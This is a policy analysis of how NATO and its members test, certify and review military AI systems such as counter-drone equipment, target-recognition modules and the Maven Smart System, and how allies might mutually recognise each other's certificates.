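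The plan does not oblige any ally to buy badged products or to test its own equipment at a range. Allies are responsible for carrying it out, and even the goal of accepting one another's certification standards applies "on a voluntary basis". Companies may feel more pressure than governments do. UK Defence Journal reports that NATO hopes the badge will become a de facto requirement for selling counter-drone equipment to allies.

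### The "NATO-tested" marketplace

Counter-drone equipment is the first large trial of this approach. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, NATO announced a marketplace that would ensure systems are "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible, and available for purchase". But in the official text of the initiative, called Drone Edge, NATO mentions a marketplace that will give allies access to a wide range of products and does not mention testing. Leaders at the summit also endorsed a package of measures to help new suppliers grow. In it, NATO asked allies to link trials to contracts they have identified in advance, so that a successful test could lead quickly to a purchase.

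The marketplace opened on 5 November, as NATO (2026) announced. The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026) reports that it offered 16 systems from five companies and that allies can buy them without another tender. Cazalet (2026), in *Procurement in one day*, lists the four scenarios that the systems are meant for:

- protecting a small site, such as a command post
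- protecting an area up to 3 km across, such as an airbase
- monitoring and protecting a 20 km stretch of border
- protecting a moving convoy up to 300 m long, at speeds of up to 50 km/h

These descriptions are a good start on specifying conditions of use. A tester could build a trial around a 300 m convoy, and a buyer with a longer convoy would know that the result might not apply. But the descriptions leave out weather, terrain and civilian air traffic, which could all affect how well software recognises a hostile drone.

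It is much less clear which tests the 16 systems have passed. Cazalet describes them as tested and verified for their scenarios, but in May, Palestini planned to sign contracts first and then test the systems against standard procedures in September. NATO's timeline includes the first Latvian test campaign but no award of a badge. At the launch, NATO set aside €3.1 million for "further testing" by allies and NATO commands, and noted that forces in allied countries and Ukraine had already deployed the selected systems.

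An earlier procurement notice shows how prior deployment can take the place of a NATO test. In *Notification of Intent to Invite Bids* (2025), the NCI Agency, the NATO body that now runs the marketplace, invited companies to compete for counter-drone contracts. Only systems that had completed full operational deployment, including field tests in representative conditions, could enter, and a representative of the company's own country had to sign a declaration confirming this. The notice is probably an early step towards the marketplace, since it has the same three categories of equipment (static, transportable and on the move) and the same sum of €3.1 million, though the dates later slipped.

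That is close to self-certification, because A's government would vouch for any of A's companies that wanted to bid, and the form did not require test data. Deployment is still useful evidence, because a test range can't fully reproduce the conditions a system meets against real drones. But a buyer would need to know how many drones the system missed and what else it fired at.

### Do these approvals cover the six principles?

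The Action Plan mentions the Principles of Responsible Use once, in a passage on accepting more risk. Leaders state there that they will adopt new products in accordance with the principles, NATO's values and international law. They do not ask anyone to check this, and they give the Review Board no part in awarding badges. The plan's testing is meant to establish whether a product is functional, reliable, interoperable, secure and suitable for military operations, according to the Atlantic Council's *Innovation ranges*.

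The 2025 notice gives the most detailed public list of what NATO wanted from counter-drone suppliers. Its selection criteria were the ability to detect, track, identify and defeat drones, compatibility with other systems, maturity, price, support and delivery time. Some of its other requirements overlap with the principles, which it does not mention. The comparison below also draws on officials' comments to reporters about the badge.

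| Principle | Related requirement in the notice or the badge | What a buyer would still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | None stated | Whether the intended use complies with the buyer's legal obligations |
| Responsibility and accountability | Training for operators and maintainers | Who approves an engagement, and how carefully they check the system's advice |
| Explainability and traceability | Secure recording and archiving | Whether operators can see why the software classed an object as hostile |
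| Reliability | Performance against drones, with a badge score for each scenario | Error rates, including false alarms, and the conditions behind each score |
| Governability | Low mental workload and "high automation" for crews of mobile systems | Whether a crew can overrule or stop the system in time |
| Bias mitigation | None stated | Whether the system mistakes some kinds of civilian aircraft more often than others |

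The approvals therefore mainly cover performance and compatibility. They directly concern reliability, touch on traceability and training, and leave most of the rest to the buyer. The notice was a summary, and the full invitation to bid may have set further requirements. Many of the products may also contain little AI. NATO did not publish the list of systems, but Cazalet expects them to combine sensors and weapons with command software that merges sensor data and automates some functions.

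This limited coverage is defensible if buyers understand it. A ministry choosing between jammers needs comparable performance figures, and Palestini promised only "reasonable assurance" of performance in a given use. But officials want the badge to let allies buy a tested product without repeating a national evaluation. That evaluation may be the only point at which B's lawyers would look at the system or B's officers would ask who approves an engagement. If B skips it because a product is "NATO-tested", B may buy the system without anyone having examined those questions.

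Better test design could cheaply close part of the gap. Test range organisers could fly a few civilian drones and a light aircraft among the targets and record how often each system classed them as hostile. That would give buyers evidence relevant to lawfulness and bias as well as reliability.

### Rules that apply on joining a NATO network

States can ignore the Board's tools at home, but they have less freedom when they join an operation. The Alliance Digital Strategy, which NATO adopted in January 2026, covers information and communications services and related digital capabilities. NATO's own bodies "shall strive" to achieve its aims, while member states are only "advised and strongly encouraged" to follow it. But it becomes mandatory for a state that joins one of the shared networks NATO sets up for an operation.

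If B sends its marked-up drone video to C's commander over such a network, the strategy binds B. Its wording is strict on compatibility, where national digital systems that support NATO's defence plans "shall comply" with agreed standards. It is looser on AI, where the strategy promotes and accelerates wide use in NATO's digital services "with consideration for" the principles, a requirement B could meet by showing that someone had considered them.

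The wording is also weaker than in 2021, when allies committed to developing and using AI "in accordance with" international law and to meeting all six principles. The new strategy does not cancel the old one. Still, C's commander can count on B's video arriving in a readable format but has no similar guarantee that its labels come from a reliable module.

NATO could use a firmer instrument, the standardisation agreement (STANAG), which each ally ratifies and implements for itself. STANAG 4107, for example, covers quality assurance. The Board's founding summary does not call for a STANAG on responsible AI.

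### The Maven Smart System

NATO's strictest AI rules apply to the Maven Smart System, which it bought from the US company Palantir, because NATO itself is the user. NATO's military headquarters, SHAPE, announced the purchase in April 2025. The system combines data from many sources and uses AI, including large language models, to support intelligence work, targeting and planning. NATO bought it only six months after defining its requirement.

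Under the 2021 strategy, NATO should have assessed the risks before deploying the system. The people in charge of it should also complete periodic self-assessments against the principles, according to the Board's founding summary. Neither text obliges NATO to publish the results, so a lack of published results doesn't show that the assessments weren't done. Outsiders also cannot learn what the assessors examined or whether anyone outside the project reviewed their work.

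Dividing responsibility between NATO and its members is a further difficulty. According to UK Defence Journal, an innovation challenge at SHAPE produced a promising way to send local reports of drone incursions into a Maven-type command system. Officials had not yet decided whether to process the reports locally or at a higher command, or where NATO's responsibility ends and a member state's begins. If B's sensor wrongly reported a hostile drone and the central system passed the report on, a self-assessment by NATO's project managers would cover only the central system's handling of the report.

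A US strike in 2026 shows why assessing such a system matters. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that the US version of Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began on 28 February. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children, and the software's part in that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

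The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. US forces may hold records that would show this. The traceability principle is meant to preserve such records, but they help allies only if the state that holds them is willing to share them.

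If the press accounts are right, testing the software's accuracy would not have been enough to prevent the strike. A system can process an old intelligence report correctly and still present a school as a military site. An assessor would have to check whether the system shows operators how old its information is, and whether they act on that warning when they have hundreds of targets to review. NATO's version may use different data, models and procedures from the American one, so it may not have the same faults or successes. NATO would need to run those checks with its own staff, at the pace it expects them to work in a war.

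## How do states certify their own systems, and when does that fail?

NATO leaves most certification to its members, and their rules differ in scope as well as strictness. The United States has detailed rules for autonomous weapons, including which officials must approve them. The United Kingdom has a policy that covers all military AI. Smaller allies have fewer specialists, and many are not known to systematically review even the legality of new weapons.

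### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it.

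The boundary depends on how specific the operator's choice is. An operator who orders an attack on a particular formation of tanks has selected a target group. If the order covers any tank of a certain model, the weapon has to find its own targets, so it counts as autonomous. A recognition module like State A's could therefore face very different rules depending on its use:

| Use of the module | Status under the directive | What the department must do |
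|---|---|---|
| On an unarmed surveillance drone | Outside the directive | Nothing under this directive |
| On an armed drone whose operator selects each vehicle | Semi-autonomous weapon | Test it realistically and review its legality |
| In a gun that defends a base against sudden drone attacks, with an operator who can stop it | Autonomous weapon, but exempt from senior review | Test it realistically and review its legality |
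| In a munition that searches an area and attacks any vehicle of a listed type | Autonomous weapon | Test it, review its legality and obtain senior approval twice |

The first row leaves a large gap, because C's commander could order a strike based on a label from an unarmed drone even though the directive never covered the software that produced the label. *Defining Autonomy*, from the US think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

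For weapons that need senior review, three officials must approve the project before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

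Approval before fielding requires evidence that the weapon works as planned. At this stage the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the three officials verify that tests have covered realistic conditions and possible enemy countermeasures. They also check that trained operators can understand the controls, that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves, and that somebody will monitor it in service. A working group advises them throughout, but its members must all be US government employees or serving military personnel, so no ally takes part.

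The directive's testing rules also apply to weapons that are exempt from senior review. After the first round of operational testing, testers must check any later software changes to make sure safety features still work. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, mission or environment change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This is close to the recertification rule A's module would need, but the Pentagon decides for itself whether a change is big enough to require a new review.

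The directive sets no pass mark, but it makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". It does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, confirmed this to reporters in 2023 and said the directive does not cover science and technology research, according to Breaking Defense.

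The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The officials who would otherwise have to approve the weapon are the ones who may request the waiver.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered in June that the directive be updated within 90 days. The deadline passed at the beginning of September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so it is impossible to say what the update changes. The Pentagon may have finished it without publishing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The law gives allied governments no similar right, although their troops may fight alongside the weapons.

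### The UK's policy on dependable AI

The British rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to AI throughout defence, so they would cover both A's module on an unarmed drone and software that sorts documents in an office.

JSP 936 turns five ethical principles from 2022 into instructions for project teams. The principles, which overlap heavily with NATO's six, are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Each major part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is answerable for how its projects apply the principles. Teams assess the ethical risks of a project and refer the more serious ones to more senior people for approval. The instructions cover a system from planning and data collection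 to testing, use and disposal.

If a British team built the module, the senior officer would want to know whom a wrong label might harm, what the training images left out and how operators would learn the module's limits. This standard mostly covers process, so the team would still have to set its own limit on errors.

The US process is narrow, but an outsider can name the officials who must approve a weapon. The British process covers many more systems, including those that only advise a commander, but it depends on judgements in hundreds of separate projects, and outsiders cannot easily tell how consistently staff apply it. UK Defence Journal reported that the ministry has no central record of AI use in policy documents, which suggests that practice may lag behind the written rules.

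### Legal reviews, the oldest form of self-certification

Sweden, a smaller ally that joined NATO in 2024, set up its Delegation for International Law Monitoring of Arms Projects in 1974, three years before states adopted Additional Protocol I and its Article 36. The armed forces and the procurement agency bring weapon projects to the delegation, whose members have legal, military, medical and technical expertise. If the members find a problem, they can press the agency to change the design, restrict how troops use the weapon or consider a different one.

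A committee like this can question test results, but it relies on others to produce them. Sweden is better placed than most allies of its size because it has a large arms industry and builds its own fighter aircraft. A country that imports nearly all its equipment may have no engineers who can challenge a foreign supplier's data.

The United States also began formal legal reviews in 1974. Reviewers there and elsewhere ask broadly similar questions about a new weapon:

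- Does a treaty or customary rule ban it outright, as with blinding lasers?
- Would it cause unnecessary suffering?
- Can troops direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects as the law requires?
- Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

If a weapon's legality depends on how troops use it, the reviewer can approve it with restrictions. Article 36 lets each state choose its review method and reviewer, and does not require the state to publish the result or tell its allies. The UK and Australia have published descriptions of their procedures, but governments rarely release the reviews themselves.

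Buchan counts fewer than 20 states known to conduct reviews. Even if all of them were in NATO, at least 13 of the alliance's 32 members would not be known to conduct reviews, though some may do so without announcing it.

AI makes the reviews harder because a system's legal acceptability depends more on where and how forces use it. A new rifle bullet causes much the same wounds in a desert as in a forest, so one set of tests can inform reviewers in many countries. In the earlier example, A's module had an error rate of 1.9% on mostly desert flights and 9.1% on mostly forest flights. A lawyer who saw only the first figure could approve the module for conditions in which it often mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

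Retraining also complicates review, because Article 36 covers "new" weapons but does not specify how much a model must change to count as new. Reviewing every retrained version would soon overwhelm a state's reviewers, but if they reviewed only the first, the state might be relying on obsolete evidence. A sensible compromise is for lawyers to approve a range of uses and error rates in advance, and for engineers to go back to the lawyers when a new version falls outside that range. Reviewers would then need enough statistical training to know whether 3,000 video frames count as 3,000 independent trials.

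### The Political Declaration

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* extends self-certification to a much wider group of states. The United States launched it at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. Endorsing states agree to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and rigorously test each system for well-defined tasks. Operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

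The declaration is not legally binding. Each state decides which steps are appropriate, carries them out and judges whether it has succeeded. States agreed to keep discussing the subject and to make their commitment public, but no state has a right to inspect another's tests. This arrangement helped attract governments with very different armed forces, but it also means that C learns little about a partner's module from the partner's endorsement of the declaration.

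The states that endorsed the declaration held their first plenary meeting in March 2024. In March 2026, the latest count the Congressional Research Service cited was from November 2024, when there were 58 endorsers. The age of that count suggests that recruitment has slowed or stopped, though states may still be cooperating out of public view. Even if the meetings never resume, states that took the declaration seriously can keep applying it at home.

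### The best case for self-certification

The first argument for letting each state certify its own systems is that the state is responsible for how its forces use them. If B's forces use the module unlawfully, B has to answer for it. An outside certifier would bear little of that responsibility, yet it could delay a system B urgently needed or approve one that B's lawyers would have rejected. Self-certification also prevents B from blaming an outside certifier for the decision.

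The certifying state also has the best evidence. A's engineers know which images they discarded and which failures they fixed, and A's forces know how they plan to use the module. An outside team would need months to learn this and might still miss something A's staff considered obvious.

Self-certification also helps states maintain secrecy. A thorough certificate lists weaknesses that an adversary could exploit, and the risk of a leak grows with each government that receives a copy. A state that expects to share its test results may also be tempted to run fewer difficult tests.

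Speed is another reason for states to certify their own systems. NATO's Claudio Palestini has pointed out that drone tactics in Ukraine have changed within weeks. A national team can test a correction overnight and send it to the front the next morning. Negotiating access for foreign assessors could take so long that the correction is no longer useful.

Finally, a state has reason to be careful because its own troops would be near the weapon if it failed, but that incentive did not prevent two fatal accidents with the US Patriot air defence system in 2003. In March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because the criteria for that class were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The aircraft's identification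 equipment had probably failed too. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot.

Today a weapon such as Patriot could probably avoid senior review under Directive 3000.09 through the exemption for supervised systems that defend bases and other installations. It would still need testing and a legal review. But the exemption depends partly on an operator being able to intervene, and Patriot's operators in 2003 had only moments to decide.

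### When the certifier wants the system fielded

A defence ministry that certifies its own systems also has to equip its forces, usually on a schedule. The Pentagon's current plans show how closely these two roles can overlap. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts one office in charge of developing, buying and fielding all unmanned systems. The office's director reports to the deputy secretary, who can also waive senior review. The under secretary for research, who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, provides the office's administrative support.

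A new Autonomous Warfare Command adds pressure. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners are due to have it operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission includes building unmanned capabilities rapidly. A Senate bill to create a similar robotics command would make its commander the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. The same officer would be responsible for both using the systems and testing whether they work.

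This arrangement leaves fewer people who can recommend a delay without missing their own targets. That does not prove that a reviewer has approved an unsafe weapon, and a commander who has to rely on a system may test it more thoroughly than a distant office would.

An assessment can go wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Britain's Ministry of Defence and its contractors had recently completed an assurance case for the Nimrod's safety, known as a safety case, but it missed the hazards that probably caused the fire. In 2009 an independent review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and so had treated the work largely as paperwork.

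The same assumption would be easy to make about A's module after a few successful deployments, and an outside reviewer would be more likely to question it.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give the Pentagon test findings from outside the programmes that develop weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons and evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met them. It also sets standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding.

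In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He justified the cut with an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work. In 2026 the Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget by a further two-thirds, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Meanwhile, the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions.

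Halving the oversight staff leaves the office less able to examine what the armed services report, because the remaining staff must either review fewer programmes or spend less time on each. The number of tests need not fall by half, since the services run most tests themselves. There is no public comparison of weapons that the office examined before and after the cut.

An ally would have trouble noticing this from a certificate, because the directive's text was the same before and after May 2025 and a weapon could go through every step in it both times. B would need to know how many people worked on the review, how long they had and whether they obtained the raw data. Any process that outsiders know only through its rules has this weakness.

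### The same words can mean different things

The US directive's central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon, type of warfare and even function. The Service interprets the policy as requiring broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces will use a weapon, rather than manual control of it.

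A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop" for autonomous capabilities. Yet the directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The two are consistent only if a person who switches the weapon on counts as being in the loop. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap.

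Allies also use other terms. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, contrasts the "appropriate human oversight" in JSP 936 with the "meaningful human control" in related British policy. In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but Australia was not among them.

States with differently worded rules may still act alike. British and American officers, for example, might approve the same weapon for the same mission, but C cannot tell from the certificates whether they would. Suppose A's reviewers think a human has exercised judgement by choosing a search area and an hour in which a munition may attack, while C's rules require someone to confirm each target. A could then honestly certify a munition that C might be unable to use. A certificate would be much more useful if it described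 what the operator does, such as confirming every target or setting a boundary and a time limit.

### Nobody outside sees a failed review

The Pentagon publishes Directive 3000.09 but not its decisions about individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say whether any weapon had gone through senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, a spokesperson had said that no weapon had needed one.

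That first period may have an innocent explanation. The department may not have been ready to field autonomous weapons, or the exemptions may have covered the ones it had. Developers may also have designed weapons to avoid the review, for example by keeping an operator's choice of target. In that case, the directive would have succeeded if the operator had a real choice, but not if the operator merely approved whatever the software suggested. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

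Publishing only approvals would not solve the problem. If State A's reviewers examined 20 systems and rejected half, while State D's examined ten and approved them all, both states would announce ten certified systems and their allies would see no difference. The rejection rate is an imperfect measure of rigour, because D's developers may have fixed their systems' faults before submitting them. But an ally that could see the reports could at least ask whether they had.

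Secrecy also slows learning. If D discovers that a common type of recognition software confuses ambulances with armoured vehicles and quietly abandons it, A, B and C could buy the same software and find the fault during a mission. Liang reports that the Senate committee's draft includes a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would be a US database, so allies would need an agreement to use it.

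### What contractors' cybersecurity reports show

The Pentagon has tried self-certification with its suppliers on a large scale. From the end of 2017, contractors that handled sensitive but unclassified defence information had to meet 110 security requirements from the US standards agency NIST, and they largely vouched for their own compliance.

In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors had not consistently met the requirements. Auditors found basic faults, such as weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. They also found that the department's contracting offices had awarded contracts without checking whether the contractors complied.

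From late 2020, contractors had to submit a self-assessment score. The maximum was 110, and unmet requirements could lower the score to −203. In 2021 MORSECORP reported 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. According to the US Justice Department, the company did not correct the score for almost a year, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. This single case doesn't establish the average error, but the 246-point gap shows that a self-reported score can be very unreliable.

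The Pentagon responded with the three-level Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves every year. Many with more sensitive information need an assessment by an accredited outside company every three years, and government assessors examine the systems at the highest level. The department planned to make the outside assessments a general condition of the relevant contracts from November 2026.

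Outside assessors need checking too. In January 2025 the inspector general reported that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorising assessment companies. A certificate from a poorly vetted assessor could be worse than an honest self-assessment, because buyers would trust it more.

Part of this experience applies to states. A defence ministry, like a contractor, saves time and money if it finds itself compliant, and errors can last for years when no one compares the report with the system. However, the cybersecurity requirements were far more precise than NATO's principles. An auditor can establish that a login lacks a second check, but it is much harder to show that a state has wrongly described its testing as "appropriate".

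But a state has a stronger reason than a contractor to find faults in its own systems. A contractor that loses defence information mainly harms its customer, whereas a state that fields a faulty weapon endangers its own forces and has to answer to its voters. But the Pentagon can withhold a contract and the Justice Department can sue, while B has no comparable power over A. B can refuse to buy the module or keep its forces out of a mission, but both options have serious drawbacks, and B would first have to discover that something was wrong.

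The contractor record therefore supports checking self-assessments, particularly where a false one would be hard to detect. It does not show that allied governments misreport their tests, or that they would accept an outside assessor as readily as a company that needs the contract would.

### Can domestic checks make up for the lack of outside ones?

Supporters of self-certification can reply that testers, auditors, legislators and judges within a state can all disagree with the officials who want a system. These checks have had successes, and they provide some of the best evidence about weapons that perform badly.

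Independent testers inside government have the most direct access to the evidence. After the Nimrod review, the UK set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying separately from the people who buy and operate aircraft. The US test office has criticised major weapons for years in an unclassified annual report, so allies that buy them can sometimes read about their faults. However, both bodies belong to defence ministries, and Hegseth's order shows that a minister can sharply reduce such an office without changing the law that created it.

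Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and mismanagement within US departments. Their audits of contractor cybersecurity exposed failures that the contracting offices had missed. But they usually examine a programme after it has begun, and they cannot study every weapon. Their independence is also limited. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

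Congress has more power and has been using it. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. It has also required notification of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The Senate committee's draft defence act for 2027 would write the directive's review into law, require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and specify test criteria. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, Liang reports. In late October, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) described safeguards as still under consideration.

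Legislators can also raise allied concerns. In a June 2026 letter to Hegseth about the coming revision of the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights. He also questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyse such risks. But a senator answers to American voters. C's parliament cannot summon Pentagon officials, and reports that help Congress may be too secret for C to read.

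Courts usually become involved after someone has died. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed soldiers and their families to pursue negligence claims over a friendly-fire incident between British tanks in Iraq in March 2003. The claimants argued that the Ministry of Defence should have provided better equipment and training for identifying targets. The ruling shows that judges will sometimes examine how a ministry equips its forces, but it came ten years after the incident and decided only that the claims could go ahead.

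Reading a state's published methods is the easiest of these checks for an ally to make. Anyone can read Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936 and look for gaps. The US defence act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. If the Pentagon published that framework, B could apply the same tests to its own models and compare the results.

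States could go further, without exposing any particular weapon, by publishing each year how many systems they reviewed, rejected, sent back for more work or exempted through a waiver, and how many reviewers they had. These figures would have shown that the Pentagon's first years passed without a senior review, and they would show any sudden loss of staff. But B could not learn from them whether A's module works over forest. For that, B needs the test report or a good reason to trust the people who wrote it.

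## How would mutual recognition of certificates work?

Under mutual recognition, country B would get either country A's test report or a reason to trust the people who wrote it. B could accept A's test data, A's certificate for a particular system, or every certificate that A's certifying body issues in an agreed field.

| What B accepts | What A has to share | What B still decides |
|---|---|---|
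| Test data for one system | The full results, the test method, the choice of images, the software version and the number of runs | Whether the results are good enough, and whether they apply to B's use |
| The certificate for one system | The requirements, the certificate with its conditions of use, and a summary of the evidence and known weaknesses | Whether B's use falls within those conditions |
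| All certificates from one body in an agreed field | The body's rules, staffing, independence and past decisions, including refusals | Whether the body is still competent, and whether each use falls within the conditions |

As B accepts more of A's certification work, A reveals less about each system and more about its own institutions. A state that wants to keep its error rates secret may therefore prefer to allow visits to its certifying body. Stanley-Lockman (2021) warned in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* that partners may hesitate to share test data if it reveals their systems' vulnerabilities. Governments may also lack the right to share the data, because most US defence contracts leave data rights with the contractor.

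Some allies already have legal agreements that let them exchange test data. In 2021 the United States had test and evaluation agreements with 11 countries, and a joint programme with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Stanley-Lockman explains that under these agreements a state can pay to use a partner's test facilities or run tests jointly. The partners can exchange results, but each draws its own conclusions.

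### How much work would recognition save?

Suppose each of NATO's 32 members fields one AI system and the other 31 all use it. If every user reassesses every system, the allies carry out

32 × 31 = 992 reassessments

in addition to the 32 assessments by the states that built the systems. With full recognition, only those 32 would remain.

The 992 reassessments are an upper limit, since few systems would interest every ally. If five other allies used each system, there would be 160. Recognition would not remove all of the users' work, because B would still have to check that A's module works with its own camera. If this check took a quarter of the effort of a full assessment, 992 checks would take as much work as 248 full assessments. Adding the original 32 brings the total to 280, far fewer than the 1,024 needed without recognition.

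Negotiating in pairs would use up part of the saving. Among 32 states there are

(32 × 31) / 2 = 496 pairs

and each pair would need an agreement. Each agreement also involves two examinations, because A has to examine B's certifying body and B has to examine A's. The allies would therefore carry out 992 examinations of certifying bodies to avoid 992 reassessments of systems.

Examining each other's certification bodies becomes worthwhile when each body certifies many systems. If every ally certified ten widely used systems before the examinations expired, the same 992 examinations would replace 9,920 reassessments. Under a single agreement, a joint team could examine each body once on behalf of all the allies, which would take only 32 examinations.

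Smaller allies have the most to gain from mutual recognition. A state with a handful of AI testers could not reassess 31 foreign systems, and frequent updates would add to the workload. Without recognition, it would have to use the systems unchecked or not use them at all.

### Setting up recognition for the drone module

A, B and C would first need common requirements for modules that recognise vehicles from the air. They could agree on a list of vehicle types, a method for counting errors, and a minimum number of separate flights. Agreeing on a pass mark would be harder. If A would let a module miss 5% of vehicles and B only 2%, they could adopt the stricter limit, or print the measured rate on the certificate and let each user apply its own limit. Printing the rate is easier to negotiate and gives C's commander more information, but B would still have to judge whether the rate is acceptable,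 which mutual recognition was supposed to make unnecessary.

The three states would then examine one another's certifying bodies. B's examiners could choose a few past cases from A's certifying body and trace each decision back to the raw test results. They would also ask whether an official responsible for delivering the module could overrule the certifiers. As a more demanding check, they could give A's testers a module with planted faults and see how many the testers find.

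For each system, A would prepare a standard evidence package. For the module, it might contain:

- the exact software version, with a digital fingerprint that lets B confirm it has received the same file
- the sources of the training and test images, and known gaps in them
- error rates for each terrain, with the number of flights as well as the number of video frames
- all test runs, including failed ones
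- the results of exercises in which operators had to catch false labels
- the uses that A's legal reviewers considered

A would not have to send all of this abroad. B's security-cleared staff could read the most sensitive results at A's laboratory and take home only their conclusions. That would reduce the risk of a leak, but B would have to trust that A had shown its visitors everything.

The certificate would state the conditions of use. Suppose it covers A's camera, open desert and daylight. B could then use it as evidence for desert patrols but not for its forest flights. B could run its own tests for the forest flights or ask A to extend the certificate. B would also have to certify the combination of module and drone, because A never tested B's camera or radio link. C's commander would rely on both certificates but have no time to read them during a mission, so the video feed could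 show the software version and a warning whenever the drone leaves the certified conditions.

After that, A and B would need to keep each other informed. A would announce each update before release and list the tests it had repeated. B would report serious errors, since most would happen on B's flights, where A could not see them. If B found that the module mistook ambulances for armoured vehicles in heavy rain, A would need to warn C and every other user quickly, even before anyone knew the cause. Such reports could reveal where and how B's forces operate, so the agreement would have to let B remove those details while still describing the fault.

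Finally, B needs the right to suspend recognition immediately and without A's consent. It should be able to suspend it for one software version or one condition of use, such as rain, without rejecting everything A's body has certified. Otherwise B might hesitate to act on a single fault. The agreement should also specify what A must do to restore recognition.

### STANAG 4107: checking a supplier on an ally's behalf

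NATO members already do part of this for ordinary defence contracts. A state that buys from a factory in another allied country can ask that country's government to monitor the supplier's work, an arrangement called government quality assurance. The latest edition of the governing agreement, NATO's *STANAG 4107* (2025), restricts requests to cases where the buyer cannot satisfactorily verify quality after delivery and needs checks at the source to deal with a known risk.

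A's module would probably qualify. B could not tell from the finished software whether A's developers had mislabelled training images or let test images leak into the training data, but an official who visited the developers regularly might notice.

NATO (2025) describes the procedure in a companion publication, AQAP-2070. B's quality authority sends A's authority a request with the contract and a description of the risks. A's authority should acknowledge the request within five working days and accept or reject it within 20. A's representative then chooses how to monitor the supplier. B may suggest methods but cannot impose them. B can ask to see the records, and it receives a closing report with the status of each risk. A normally provides the service free of charge.

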